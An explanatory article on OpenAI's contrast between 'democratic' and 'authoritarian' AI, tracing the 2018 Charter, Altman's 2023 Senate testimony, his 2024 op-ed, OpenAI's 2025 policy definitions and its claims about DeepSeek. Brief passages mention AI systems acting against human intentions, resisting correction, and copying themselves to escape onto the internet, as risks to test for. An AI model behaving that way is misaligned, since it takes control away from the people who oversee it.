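# OpenAI's contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI since 2024

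## What had OpenAI said about races and rivals before 2024?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Since July 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its policy staff have described AI development as a contest between "democratic AI", led by the United States and its allies, and "authoritarian AI", which they associate chiefly with China. They have used this contest to justify many requests to governments, and OpenAI has organized large data-center projects around it. The company also says its purpose is to make advanced AI safe and beneficial. In its early years it counted a race between developers among the dangers, a view that the newer position only partly replaced.

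OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit in San Francisco. By 2023, according to Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), the nonprofit controlled a subsidiary that could earn profits for investors up to a fixed cap, and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars without getting a board seat. OpenAI's goal throughout was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

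Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at any given time, and so the closest to AGI. Training one takes so much compute, meaning chips, data centers and the power to run them, that Altman expected only a few companies ever to manage it. Governments can restrict access to compute through export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and related technology to certain countries. The United States began to restrict China's access to the leading AI chips in October 2022. Safety researchers worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person or a government directs the system to do harm. The difference matters for any claim that the right country has to reach AGI first, because a well-meaning government can avoid misusing a system and still lose control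 of it.

### The Charter of 2018

In April 2018, Clark (2018) explained OpenAI's work to a panel of the House of Representatives and described AI safety as the technical study of how to keep increasingly powerful systems predictable and interpretable. The argument about races appears instead in OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles published the same year.

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It wrote that it would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. On paper, then, OpenAI did not need to be first. It worried that the late stage of AGI development could turn into "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI did not explain how this would happen, but the mechanism is easy to infer. Testing a system, finding out why it misbehaves and repairing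 it all take time, and a developer that spends a month on this work loses a month of its lead over a close rival. The rival faces the same choice, so each has a reason to cut the work short even if both would prefer that everyone were careful. Systems are most powerful late in development, so skipping a precaution is most dangerous just when the reward for arriving first is largest.

OpenAI's remedy was the stop-and-assist clause, a promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. This would take OpenAI out of the race and add its researchers and computers to the other project, which could then slow down.

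OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements" but said a typical trigger for the promise might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise would therefore take effect on a forecast, well before anyone had a finished system to inspect, and the Charter does not say who would make that forecast. It also does not define "safety-conscious" or "value-aligned". "Safety-conscious" could mean that a developer has passed some standard of testing, or only that it employs people who worry about safety. "Value-aligned" leaves open whose values count, and OpenAI would be judging a competitor's values while still competing with it.

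The clause also commits OpenAI to stand down only for a rival that is value-aligned and safety-conscious. It makes no promise about a careless or hostile project that is close to AGI, so read literally, it leaves OpenAI free to race one. Under another heading of the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. The Charter mentions neither democracy nor any country. The closest it comes is a commitment to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Someone who believed that a Chinese project could not be value-aligned could still have used the clause's wording to justify racing it, though OpenAI did not draw that inference in the Charter.

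OpenAI still treated the clause as current in early 2023. Its February essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the promise to assist others "instead of racing with them" and the cap on investors' returns as two ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

### Licenses and inspectors

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and on 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee and asked for regulation. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator John Kennedy asked him what he would do if it were up to him. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. He also wanted to require models to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release, such as the ability to copy themselves and escape onto the internet, with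 independent audits of the results.

Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a license, but that he preferred a capability threshold. As examples, he suggested a model that could manipulate people's beliefs or one that could help create novel biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licenses were meant for systems on the way to AGI, not for the models of 2023. His written testimony made a slightly softer request, for "licensing or registration requirements".

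Altman's testimony already contained much of the later argument in outline, including the rivalry with China. He told the senators that powerful AI had to be developed with democratic values in mind, "and this means that U.S. leadership is critical". When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, the first danger Altman named was that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress".

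He wanted to use American leadership differently, though, as a way to get common rules. He told Senator Richard Durbin that the United States should act first but that "to be effective, we do need something global", and he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear programs. He thought this could work because the United States had enough power over the chip supply chain and the companies involved to set standards that other countries would have to join.

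Senator Josh Hawley then asked about an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training models beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Altman rejected the letter's approach and said that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed pause. He added that he expected there would be times when developers found something they did not understand and "really do need to take a pause". He did not mention other countries. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, objected that the world would not wait and that America's adversaries were moving ahead.

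Six days after the hearing, Altman, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, published a post on the governance of superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than AGI. They proposed that the leading developers coordinate with one another. According to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (Fox News), they suggested that major governments could set up a joint project or that annual growth rates could be curbed. Fortune (2023) reported that existing AI efforts could become part of the joint project. The post also made a stronger version of the nuclear analogy that the Senate had heard. *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* (International Business Times) quoted its proposal that any effort above a threshold of capability or compute would have to answer to an international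 authority with the power to inspect systems, require audits and "place restrictions on degrees of deployment".

Both proposals address the danger the Charter had identified. Limits on growth would remove the reward for rushing, and if an inspector had access to every project, developers would not have to guess whether their competitors were cutting corners. Neither mechanism works if China stays outside it. Senator Lindsey Graham had made this point to Altman at the hearing, and Altman had accepted its substance, saying that a world organization might not be necessary but that some set of controls would need to have global effect.

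In the post, the three founders also described superintelligence as inevitable, The Decoder reported, because of its benefits, its falling cost and the number of people trying to build it. They thought that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway, and concluded that the world had to govern the technology well. But someone who agrees that superintelligence is inevitable and doubts that governments will agree on inspections could conclude instead that what matters is who builds it first.

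### The appeal in Beijing

On 10 June 2023 Altman spoke by video link to a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy is a nonprofit research institute supported by the Chinese science ministry and the city government, according to Inquirer's *OpenAI CEO Asks China For AI Rule Making*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) described the speech as a call for China to play a key role in shaping the guardrails for new AI systems.

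Altman's remarks on research are the best attested. He told the audience that China had some of the best AI talent in the world, and that because alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) was so difficult for advanced systems, solving it "requires the best minds from around the world". American and Philippine outlets carried that passage, as did Global Times (2023), a Chinese state newspaper, in nearly the same words. ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he also hoped Chinese researchers would "make great contributions". He was speaking eight months into the American chip restrictions, and OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in China, as Tech Wire Asia noted in *OpenAI reaches out to China for AI safety guidelines*.

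The speech treats alignment as a shared scientific problem, in which progress in Beijing would help developers in San Francisco. This view is reasonable for the risk of losing control of AI, since a method that keeps a system correctable works regardless of who runs it. Such a method does much less to prevent deliberate misuse by a government.

It is unclear how far Altman would have accepted binding rules in practice. At the end of May he said that OpenAI might pull out of the European Union if its proposed AI laws took effect, and Business Standard (2023) reported the clash with regulators that followed. At the Senate hearing Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a persistent critic of the industry, supported a licensing agency but warned that large companies could use one to keep small competitors out. He also told the senators that "missions drift", giving OpenAI's dependence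 on Microsoft as his example, though he later vouched for Altman's sincerity about the risks. OpenAI's 2023 statements are good evidence of what it was prepared to advocate in public, but weaker evidence of what it would have done once a rule worked against its interests.

### "Democratic" as public participation

In 2023 OpenAI also used the word "democratic" to mean public participation in setting rules for AI, a sense unrelated to China. That May its nonprofit announced a program called "Democratic Inputs to AI", which gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for a broad public to decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. Some teams worked on online deliberation, and others on methods for turning people's stated views into guidance for a model.

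Altman's exchanges with Senator Cory Booker at the hearing that month best show the thinking behind the program. Booker was worried that a few companies would control the technology. Altman agreed that very few would be able to train frontier models, and said it was therefore important to "democratize the inputs to these systems", meaning the values that developers train them to follow. He said this material "has got to come very broadly from society". The superintelligence post similarly called for the global public to weigh in on how such systems would work, AI Business reported in *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power*.

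"Democratic" in this sense describes a procedure for making decisions about AI, which a company in any country can follow or not. An American company that set its models' rules behind closed doors would not be following it. In his opening statement that same morning, Altman had instead described "democratic values" as something American leadership would secure. He did not explain how the two senses were connected.

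### From a hazard to a contest

In July 2024 Altman set out the contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI in an op-ed. By May 2025 he was telling senators that America was winning and would need "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" to stay ahead. Fortune (2025) described that testimony as "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. He had already spoken of American leadership and the risk of a faster China in 2023, but he now gave them more weight. The Charter treated the race itself as the danger, and its remedy was for someone to stop competing. The later account takes the race as given and treats losing it as the danger, so measures that slow the leader, which the older reasoning would have welcomed, start to look dangerous.

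OpenAI did not announce that it had given up the earlier view, and the Charter was still on its website in June 2026 with the stop-and-assist clause intact. Some press coverage has focused instead on the mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, showed that OpenAI cut it in 2024 to a single sentence that doesn't mention safety, and Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connected the loss of the word "safely" with the company's restructuring as a for-profit. The remaining sentence is almost word for word the 2018 Charter's definition of the mission, but the Charter follows it with separate commitments on long-term safety.

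The clearest sign of movement is in the five principles that Altman (2026) published as *Our principles* in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) said in June that they also guide its policy work. They contain no promise to stop competing with anyone. Under the first, "Democratization", Altman opposed the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few" and called for democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI, which is close to the participatory meaning of "democratic" in 2023. Under "Resilience", he wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He did not exclude Chinese efforts. He also did not say what would trigger such a period, whereas the Charter had given a loose trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

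## What did Sam Altman argue in his July 2024 op-ed?

The Washington Post published Sam Altman's op-ed "Who will control the future of AI?" on 25 July 2024. Altman described two possible futures, one led by the United States and its allies and the other by authoritarian governments, and told readers that they had to choose between them.

He had sounded less certain eleven weeks earlier, at an online event held by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (Brookings, 2024), he put OpenAI "clearly on the side of the US and our allies" but also wanted AI to benefit people living under governments that OpenAI disagreed with. He said the company argued all the time about how to balance these aims and had no answer. He wanted a US-led coalition to be "fairly broadly inclusive", with "rules of the club" for the most catastrophic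 harms. He was hopeful that the Chinese government also wanted to reduce catastrophic risk, and thought the United States should try hard to reach an agreement with it on the most serious safety issues.

### The argument step by step

Altman did not number his steps, but the op-ed comes down to six premises and a conclusion.

1. AI is advancing so fast that the world faces a choice between two futures. In one, the United States and allied nations spread the technology's benefits and open access to it. In the other, "nations or movements that don't share our values" use it to cement and expand their power.
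2. There is no third option.
3. The United States has the lead (as of July 2024) but could lose it, because authoritarian governments will spend enormous sums to catch up.
4. Authoritarian governments would keep the benefits of AI to themselves. If they took the lead, they would force companies to share user data, find new ways to spy on their citizens and build new cyberweapons.
5. Nobody can get the most benefit from AI at the least risk unless the democratic vision prevails.
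6. The nations and technologists who are ahead have a responsibility to make the choice now.

Altman concluded that the United States should lead a coalition of like-minded countries, with a strategy for staying ahead. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*, quoted his passages on the two futures and the American lead, and Axios (2024) quoted his passage on what authoritarian governments would do.

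Altman gave two pieces of evidence that the US lead in AI was in danger. Russian President Vladimir Putin had said that the winner of the AI race would "become the ruler of the world", and China had said it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Both statements date from 2017. They show that Russia and China wanted to win the race, but not how close they were to catching up in July 2024.

Other evidence from the time suggests that the American lead was large. In *Chips for Peace*, an essay published in Lawfare two weeks before the op-ed, O'Keefe (2024) counted four leading frontier developers, all of them American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. He also wrote that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 percent of the chip supply chain's value. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says the US has to do 4 things* (2024) cited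 Stanford figures that put private AI investment in 2023 at over $67 billion in the United States and close to $8 billion in China. Those figures leave out the state spending that Altman was warning about.

Altman attributed the U.S. lead in AI to a political system that "has empowered U.S. companies, entrepreneurs and academics". This explanation is in some tension with his worry about losing the lead. If political freedom produced it, a government that denies that freedom should find it hard to catch up by spending. He may have thought enough money could make up for the lack of freedom, but he didn't say so.

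Some of the harms he listed also don't depend on who is ahead. A government can spy on its own citizens without the most advanced AI, so an American lead would do little to prevent that. A lead matters more for cyberweapons, because a defender with better AI can find and fix weaknesses before an attacker uses them. Altman did not explain how a government would force foreign companies to hand over user data. That would take leverage, presumably control of a technology the companies couldn't do without.

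### The four proposals

Altman's first proposal was for American companies to protect their model weights and training data from hackers, with the government's help. Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are very expensive to produce, but a thief who copies them can run the model on other hardware and remove its safeguards. Altman presented better security as a way for the coalition to keep its lead, but it would also make AI safer. He had made that connection at Brookings, where he imagined developers successfully aligning an AI system and then suffering a security breach that "negates a lot of that". He admitted that he did not know how to stop adversaries from stealing everything OpenAI built. In the op-ed, he suggested that AI would help human analysts spot risks and respond to attacks.

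His second proposal was for government and industry to build far more data centers and power plants together. "Infrastructure is destiny," he wrote, crediting early fiber-optic and coaxial lines with putting the United States at the center of the digital revolution for decades. He expected construction to create jobs across the country, and he wanted substantial investment in training researchers and engineers. At Brookings he had said he felt fairly good about chip supply but that finding enough energy to run the chips looked "super hard." He hoped private companies would pay for most of the building and wanted the government to speed up permits. In an interview with Axios the day before the op-ed appeared, he also pressed state governments to do more about power, water and manufacturing.

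Third, he asked for a "commercial diplomacy policy". Many countries were racing to build their own data centers, and Altman wanted the United States to set rules for which chips, training data and code those centers could hold. He thought some code and data might be too sensitive to leave the country. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* reported that he was urging additional export controls, but he asked for "clarity" about how the United States intended to apply them, which could mean tighter controls or looser ones. He later doubted that the chip bans were effective at all, according to The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's AI surge*.

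The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* reported that Altman also saw open-source models, which other developers can run and modify, as a way to strengthen alliances. He wrote that the contest was about "exporting the values that the technology upholds". The idea seems to be that developers who build on American models come to depend on American technology, and that their products inherit what the original developer trained the models to do or refuse. The Decoder pointed out that studies had found ChatGPT to be politically left-leaning and that OpenAI might export this bias too.

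The last proposal was for new ways to set international norms for AI, with a focus on safety and a role for the Global South. Altman suggested several models:

- **A nuclear-style agency.** Altman now called his earlier idea of a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency "just one potential model".
- **A network of safety institutes with a fund.** Countries such as Britain and Japan were setting up government institutes to test advanced AI. Altman suggested linking them and creating an investment fund to help countries that followed "democratic AI protocols" to expand their computing capacity. A government would accept the rules in return for compute, but he did not describe the rules.
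- **A body like ICANN.** The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. The American government established it in 1998, and it is now an independent nonprofit.

These models differ greatly in how much power they would give anyone over an AI developer. The nuclear agency sends inspectors to check whether countries are complying with treaties they have signed. The safety institutes of 2024 mostly relied on developers for voluntary access. ICANN has authority because a website needs an address that the rest of the internet recognizes, but a company needs nothing comparable from an international body to train an AI model. In the op-ed, the inspections Altman had wanted in 2023 were one possibility among several. He was still proposing an international body in July 2026, when he called in the Financial Times for a US-led forum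 that would set standards and share the technology with countries and companies that followed them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

In the op-ed, Altman wrote that setting norms would require the United States to engage with China, as it does on other global issues, and to keep talking. Most summaries left this out, including those in Fortune, Axios, The Decoder and Business Insider. *The Future of AI* (Losey, 2024), a commentary addressed largely to lawyers, mentioned it, but also credited Altman with the idea that digital diplomacy could prevent an AI arms race, which looks like Losey's own interpretation. Losey also quoted Altman as writing that AI's benefits must reach "all of humanity, not just a select few" and that "the future of AI is the future of humanity". Neither line appeared in the four outlets'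 July coverage, and it isn't safe to attribute them to Altman.

Even so, the call for dialogue is a small part of a plan for staying ahead of China, and the plan gives China a much smaller role than Altman's speech to the Beijing conference did a year earlier.

### Is there really no third option?

Each of Altman's two futures combines a claim about who leads with a claim about what the leader does. In the democratic future the United States leads and spreads the benefits, and in the authoritarian one its rivals lead and keep the benefits to themselves. These definitions don't rule out a future in which the United States leads but a few people keep most of the power, since a government or company in a democracy could use AI to entrench itself. Altman's phrase "nations or movements" could include an authoritarian movement that wins an election, but none of his proposals would guard against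 one. Secure model weights and a large supply of data centers would be as useful to a government it formed as to the previous one.

AI capabilities might also spread so widely that nobody dominates. Some of Altman's suggestions, such as open-source models and a fund for computing capacity, would help spread them among friendly countries. This would make it harder for any one government to coerce the others, but it would also put dangerous capabilities in more hands. Altman did not discuss whether this would be better than an American lead.

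The op-ed's most important omission is joint limits, in which rivals agree to restrict the most dangerous systems and check each other's compliance. Altman's own nuclear example suggests such an agreement, since both China and Russia belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency. There were also signs in 2024 that China might be interested. In August, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found "mounting evidence" in research papers, public statements and government documents that China shared the concern about extreme risks. It considered a major Communist Party policy document from July potentially significant.

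China's public statements have since become more direct. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted President Xi Jinping calling for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it has an interest in finding such statements. The statements also fall well short of accepting inspectors. The evidence therefore shows that joint limits were worth exploring in 2024, but not that China would have agreed to any.

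Altman could reply that he was talking about what is realistic, and that rivals will accept limits only if the United States negotiates from a position of strength. This would fit what he told the Senate in 2023 about the uses of American power over chips. But it would make joint limits a third option, with the American lead as a means of reaching them. A strategy built on that idea would have to explain what the United States would offer in exchange for limits, and when. Altman explained neither in the op-ed.

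O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, had tried to work this out. He also started from an American lead and a coalition of allies, but he wanted to use them to support three commitments. Member countries would regulate their own frontier developers to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips. He thought most states willing to follow the rules should be able to join, and he left open whether to limit membership to democracies.

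O'Keefe admitted that nobody yet knew whether governments could monitor and enforce such an agreement at an acceptable cost. Altman's plan has rough equivalents for the benefit-sharing and the controls on outsiders, but not for O'Keefe's first commitment, because Altman did not ask the United States to regulate its own developers.

O'Keefe also worried that future models could help people make biological weapons, and that developers might be unable to control AI agents more capable than humans. Neither danger is on Altman's list of harms, which are all things a government would do on purpose with AI that works as intended. Most of Altman's premises therefore concern power, meaning who leads, who might catch up and what they would do with a lead, and his title, "Who will control the future of AI?", assumes that someone will control it. Risk comes in with the fifth premise, which links reducing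 it to the success of the democratic vision.

A more modest argument still holds despite these objections. Someone who accepts that there are more than two possible futures can still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, and can support better security and careful chip rules for that reason. Altman went further, writing that for people who want a more democratic world, "history tells us our only choice" is an AI strategy that will help create it. Readers who think his two futures are the only ones possible are likely to see any measure that slows American developers as help for the authoritarian side.

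### The first responses

OpenAI had faced several controversies in the months before the op-ed. In May 2024 it released GPT-4o with a voice that the actor Scarlett Johansson called "eerily similar" to hers. She had earlier turned down Altman's request to use her voice. OpenAI denied the voice was hers but withdrew it. Safety researchers resigned the same month. OpenAI then appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general, to its board, and Edward Snowden, who had exposed surveillance by the National Security Agency, told people never to trust the company. Ma presented these events as background to the op-ed, along with the complaint from Elon Musk and others that OpenAI had abandoned its original purpose for commercial success.

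GZERO Media speculated that Altman was offering more detailed policies because Kamala Harris had entered the presidential race and he could no longer count on a hands-off Republican administration in January. Altman told Axios that OpenAI would work with whoever won and that AI was much more an issue for the country than for either party.

Several early critics thought the op-ed served OpenAI's interests. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion" so that the government would subsidize it. The Decoder found his worries about authoritarian control reasonable but thought his suggestions favored OpenAI and read like a wish list. The charge is plausible, because OpenAI needed data centers and electricity whether or not it was competing with China. O'Keefe had warned that governments might enforce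 safety rules less strictly against their national champions.

The journalist Robert Wright later tried to test the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the threat from China for lobbying purposes. In *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT*, Wright (2025) had ChatGPT compare what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had written to the Trump administration about AI policy. It ranked OpenAI first both for stressing the need to beat China and for asking for government support. This is very weak evidence, since it covers three companies and relies on a chatbot's judgment, and Wright conceded that the second-place rankings did not neatly fit his theory. Altman could also be self-interested and still be right. O'Keefe had argued for a US-led coalition after leaving OpenAI, so the case for one does not depend on Altman's motives.

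GZERO Media reported that Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, objected that Altman did not mention how AI's demand for electricity affects the climate. She also found it ironic that he worried about hackers stealing training data from companies like OpenAI. In her view, those companies had stolen the data from the people who created it, an accusation his op-ed does not address.

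In its newsletter that day, Axios (2024) described the challenge as balancing the pressure to move faster than authoritarian rivals against the care needed to keep AI systems safe. Altman's four proposals mostly concern moving faster than those rivals.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for mandatory safety rules, made the sharpest criticism on the day the op-ed appeared. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), the group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls. But he called the safety part of the agenda "vaporware" because Altman was not asking for any immediate regulation. In his view, Altman requested investments that would benefit OpenAI's business, then made vague suggestions about an international body in the distant future. In October, the group's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and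 Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) contrasted Altman's call for regulation in 2023 with his requests for public subsidies a year later.

"Vaporware" is unfair to the security proposal, since keeping dangerous models away from thieves is a real safety measure that companies could start on immediately. The complaint about regulation is harder to answer. In May, Altman had told Brookings that he wanted a system of safety tests for powerful models, with rules for any that the tests showed to be dangerous. He had also said that he could not see how Congress would enact anything, which may be why he left the idea out. But a national newspaper op-ed about what the government needed to get right would have been a good place to ask for it. Better security does nothing about a model that is dangerous because of how its developer trained it, and for that problem Altman offered only the norms that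 a future international body might set.

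## What does OpenAI mean by democratic and authoritarian AI?

Altman's 2024 op-ed described two futures without defining the kind of AI that belonged to each. A definition came in January 2025, in an "Economic Blueprint" that OpenAI wrote for the United States. OpenAI (2025) repeated it almost word for word on 13 March, in a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting ideas for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Chris Lehane, the company's vice president for global affairs, described democratic AI there as AI "shaped by the democratic principles America has always stood for". He listed three principles:

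- A free market, with free and fair competition that drives innovation.
- Freedom for developers and users to direct "our tools" as they see fit. In exchange, they follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" that help keep AI safe, and someone holds them accountable if they don't.
- Preventing governments from using AI to amass power and control their citizens, or to threaten or coerce other states.

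OpenAI did not write a matching list for authoritarian AI. In March it used the term for any AI that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) builds. It came closest to defining the term in May 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries, a program of partnerships with foreign governments, and promised an alternative to "authoritarian versions of AI that would deploy it to consolidate power". By that wording, AI is authoritarian because of what a government does with it, which is the opposite of the third principle.

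The May announcement also loosened the definition of democratic AI. OpenAI now offered the three principles as examples, and it dropped any mention of coercing other states and of the safety standards that users were supposed to follow in exchange for their freedom. Safety, already a small part of the definition, was now absent from it, although OpenAI listed security and safety controls elsewhere in the announcement among the things it would provide.

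### What the definition leaves out

The principles do not include elections, courts, legislatures or a free press. The first two describe a market economy with permissive software licenses. A one-party state could satisfy both by letting companies compete and letting customers use their products freely. Only the third concerns political power, and it restricts only governments. It would not stop a company from amassing power or give the public a say over the developer.

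In May, OpenAI wrote that its principles "discourage the concentration of power". Limiting the power of companies would depend mostly on competition. But if only a few companies can train frontier models, as Altman expected, competition is a weak check on any of them.

The third principle also needs someone to enforce it. In a democracy, courts, legislatures and voters do that, but OpenAI named none of them. In the March submission, it wrote that people needed protection both from autocratic powers and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy" that would keep them from the benefits of AGI. It was partly objecting to hundreds of bills in elected American state legislatures. OpenAI may have been right that many of these bills were bad, but the legislatures would still have been acting democratically if they had passed them.

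*Star-Spangled AI*, a critique of the Blueprint by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accused OpenAI of suggesting that only unrestricted development could fit democratic values. This goes too far, because the second principle requires users and developers to follow standards. But the group was right that OpenAI had tied democratic values closely to light regulation, and OpenAI did not say who would write the standards or whether they would be binding.

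OpenAI's later statements on national security fill some of these gaps. When it published its National Security Principles in 2026, OpenAI wrote that governments must deploy AI in ways that reinforce "democratic accountability, meaningful human judgment, and the rule of law". In the principles, it described itself as "not the right institution to oversee government use of AI" and said its work with governments should include the bodies that oversee police and security agencies. This gives the third principle some enforcers but leaves open who oversees OpenAI.

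### Three meanings of "democratic"

When OpenAI calls AI democratic, it can mean that the model comes from a democratic country, that the model behaves in a certain way, or that people make decisions about it democratically. Any of these can be true without the others. An American company could train a model to flatter the president, and a Chinese company could release one that discusses every government frankly.

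Most of OpenAI's statements distinguish democratic from authoritarian AI by country. In May 2025, OpenAI listed building a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" as one of three principles behind OpenAI for Countries. The March submission contrasted "American-led AI" with "CCP-led AI". In *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), a set of proposals for Europe, OpenAI wrote that China was advancing "its autocratic version of AI". A model from France or Japan could satisfy all three principles, so AI does not have to be American to be democratic. Yet in March OpenAI also wanted other countries to use AI according to "democratic principles set out by the US government", which would let one government decide what counts as democratic.

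The second principle is mainly about behavior, specifically whether users can direct a model as they see fit. OpenAI complicated this in February 2026 with *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, where it described how it adapts ChatGPT to different countries and wrote that AI should respect local laws and reflect local norms and values. A Chinese chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square also respects local law. To distinguish its own approach from that chatbot's, a developer has to decide which local laws its model will not follow.

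OpenAI makes the fewest statements about decision-making. In May 2025 it said it was excited to work on "future directions for global democratic input to shape AI", which recalls its 2023 "Democratic Inputs to AI" grants, but the announcement described no way for anyone to provide that input. The third principle also fits best under decision-making, because a government's use of AI depends more on the institutions around that government than on where the model came from or how it answers questions.

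People can easily use evidence for one of these meanings to support another. If a Chinese model censors its answers, that is good evidence about its behavior, weaker evidence that the Chinese state runs the company, and no evidence that the public has any control over an American developer. OpenAI moves between all of these meanings in its case against DeepSeek.

### The claims about DeepSeek

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and modify them. In March, OpenAI told the White House that R1's reasoning was "at best on par with several US models" but that its release showed the American lead to be "not wide" and narrowing. It also made several claims about the risks of using DeepSeek:

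- The Chinese state subsidizes and controls the company.
- The CCP could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, so it is risky to build on them in critical infrastructure.
- Chinese law requires DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand, and the company uses this data to train better systems for the CCP.
- DeepSeek's models are more willing than others to explain how to commit identity fraud, steal intellectual property and do other illicit things.

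OpenAI gave no source for its claim that DeepSeek is state-subsidized. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, replied that DeepSeek "is not state-subsidized, and its use is not state-controlled", but also gave no evidence. DeepSeek's parent company is a hedge fund, High-Flyer, so its money could come from a private source.

The evidence on state control is better, though most of it shows only connections. The U.S. House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party linked DeepSeek's infrastructure to ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent and the state-owned telecommunications company China Mobile. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, reported that DeepSeek had become integral to the Chinese army's work on its healthcare system. Neither finding shows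 that officials run the company, and American AI companies also sell to the U.S. military.

A better argument for control is that a 2023 government directive requires the country's AI developers to teach their models "core socialist values", which in practice means the party's positions (The Washington Times, 2025). So the state does dictate some of DeepSeek's output, but OpenAI's claim was broader.

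OpenAI's brief claim that DeepSeek is state-subsidized is important to its argument. The Internet Governance Project accused OpenAI of contradicting its own first principle by praising free competition while asking the government to keep a Chinese competitor out. If DeepSeek does receive state money, OpenAI can reply that the competition was never fair. Otherwise, its case for excluding DeepSeek rests on security alone.

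OpenAI said that forced manipulation could happen but did not allege that it had. The Internet Governance Project replied that no major breach of American national security attributed to China had ever relied on Chinese-owned apps or equipment. That record is somewhat reassuring about consumer apps, but it offers little evidence about a language model that runs part of a power grid, because almost nobody had used one that way by 2025. China does have the power to compel its companies, so a cautious grid operator would have good reason to avoid DeepSeek even without evidence of tampering.

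### A model or an app?

The Internet Governance Project's most useful objection is that OpenAI confused the DeepSeek model, which people can download and change, with the DeepSeek app, which sends what people type to a service based in China.

The risk to user data depends on whether people use DeepSeek's app or run its downloaded model themselves. A hospital that runs R1 on its own computers sends nothing to DeepSeek, so no Chinese law can make the company hand over the hospital's data. The app does pose a risk, although its size is uncertain. The House Select Committee on the CCP cited researchers at Feroot Security who found hard-coded links to China Mobile in the app's web login page, but it acknowledged that the extent of data transmission "remains unconfirmed". OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek's users give up their privacy and security because DeepSeek is subsidized, controlled and "freely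 available", but that is wrong for anyone who runs the downloaded model on their own machines.

But the distinction does not resolve OpenAI's other concerns about the model. OpenAI's warning about critical infrastructure was about building on DeepSeek's models, so the distinction does not weaken it. A downloaded copy can also have biases and weak safeguards. Promptfoo, a Silicon Valley security firm, asked DeepSeek 1,156 sensitive questions in January 2025 and found that it followed party policy "even in the open-source model", according to The Washington Times.

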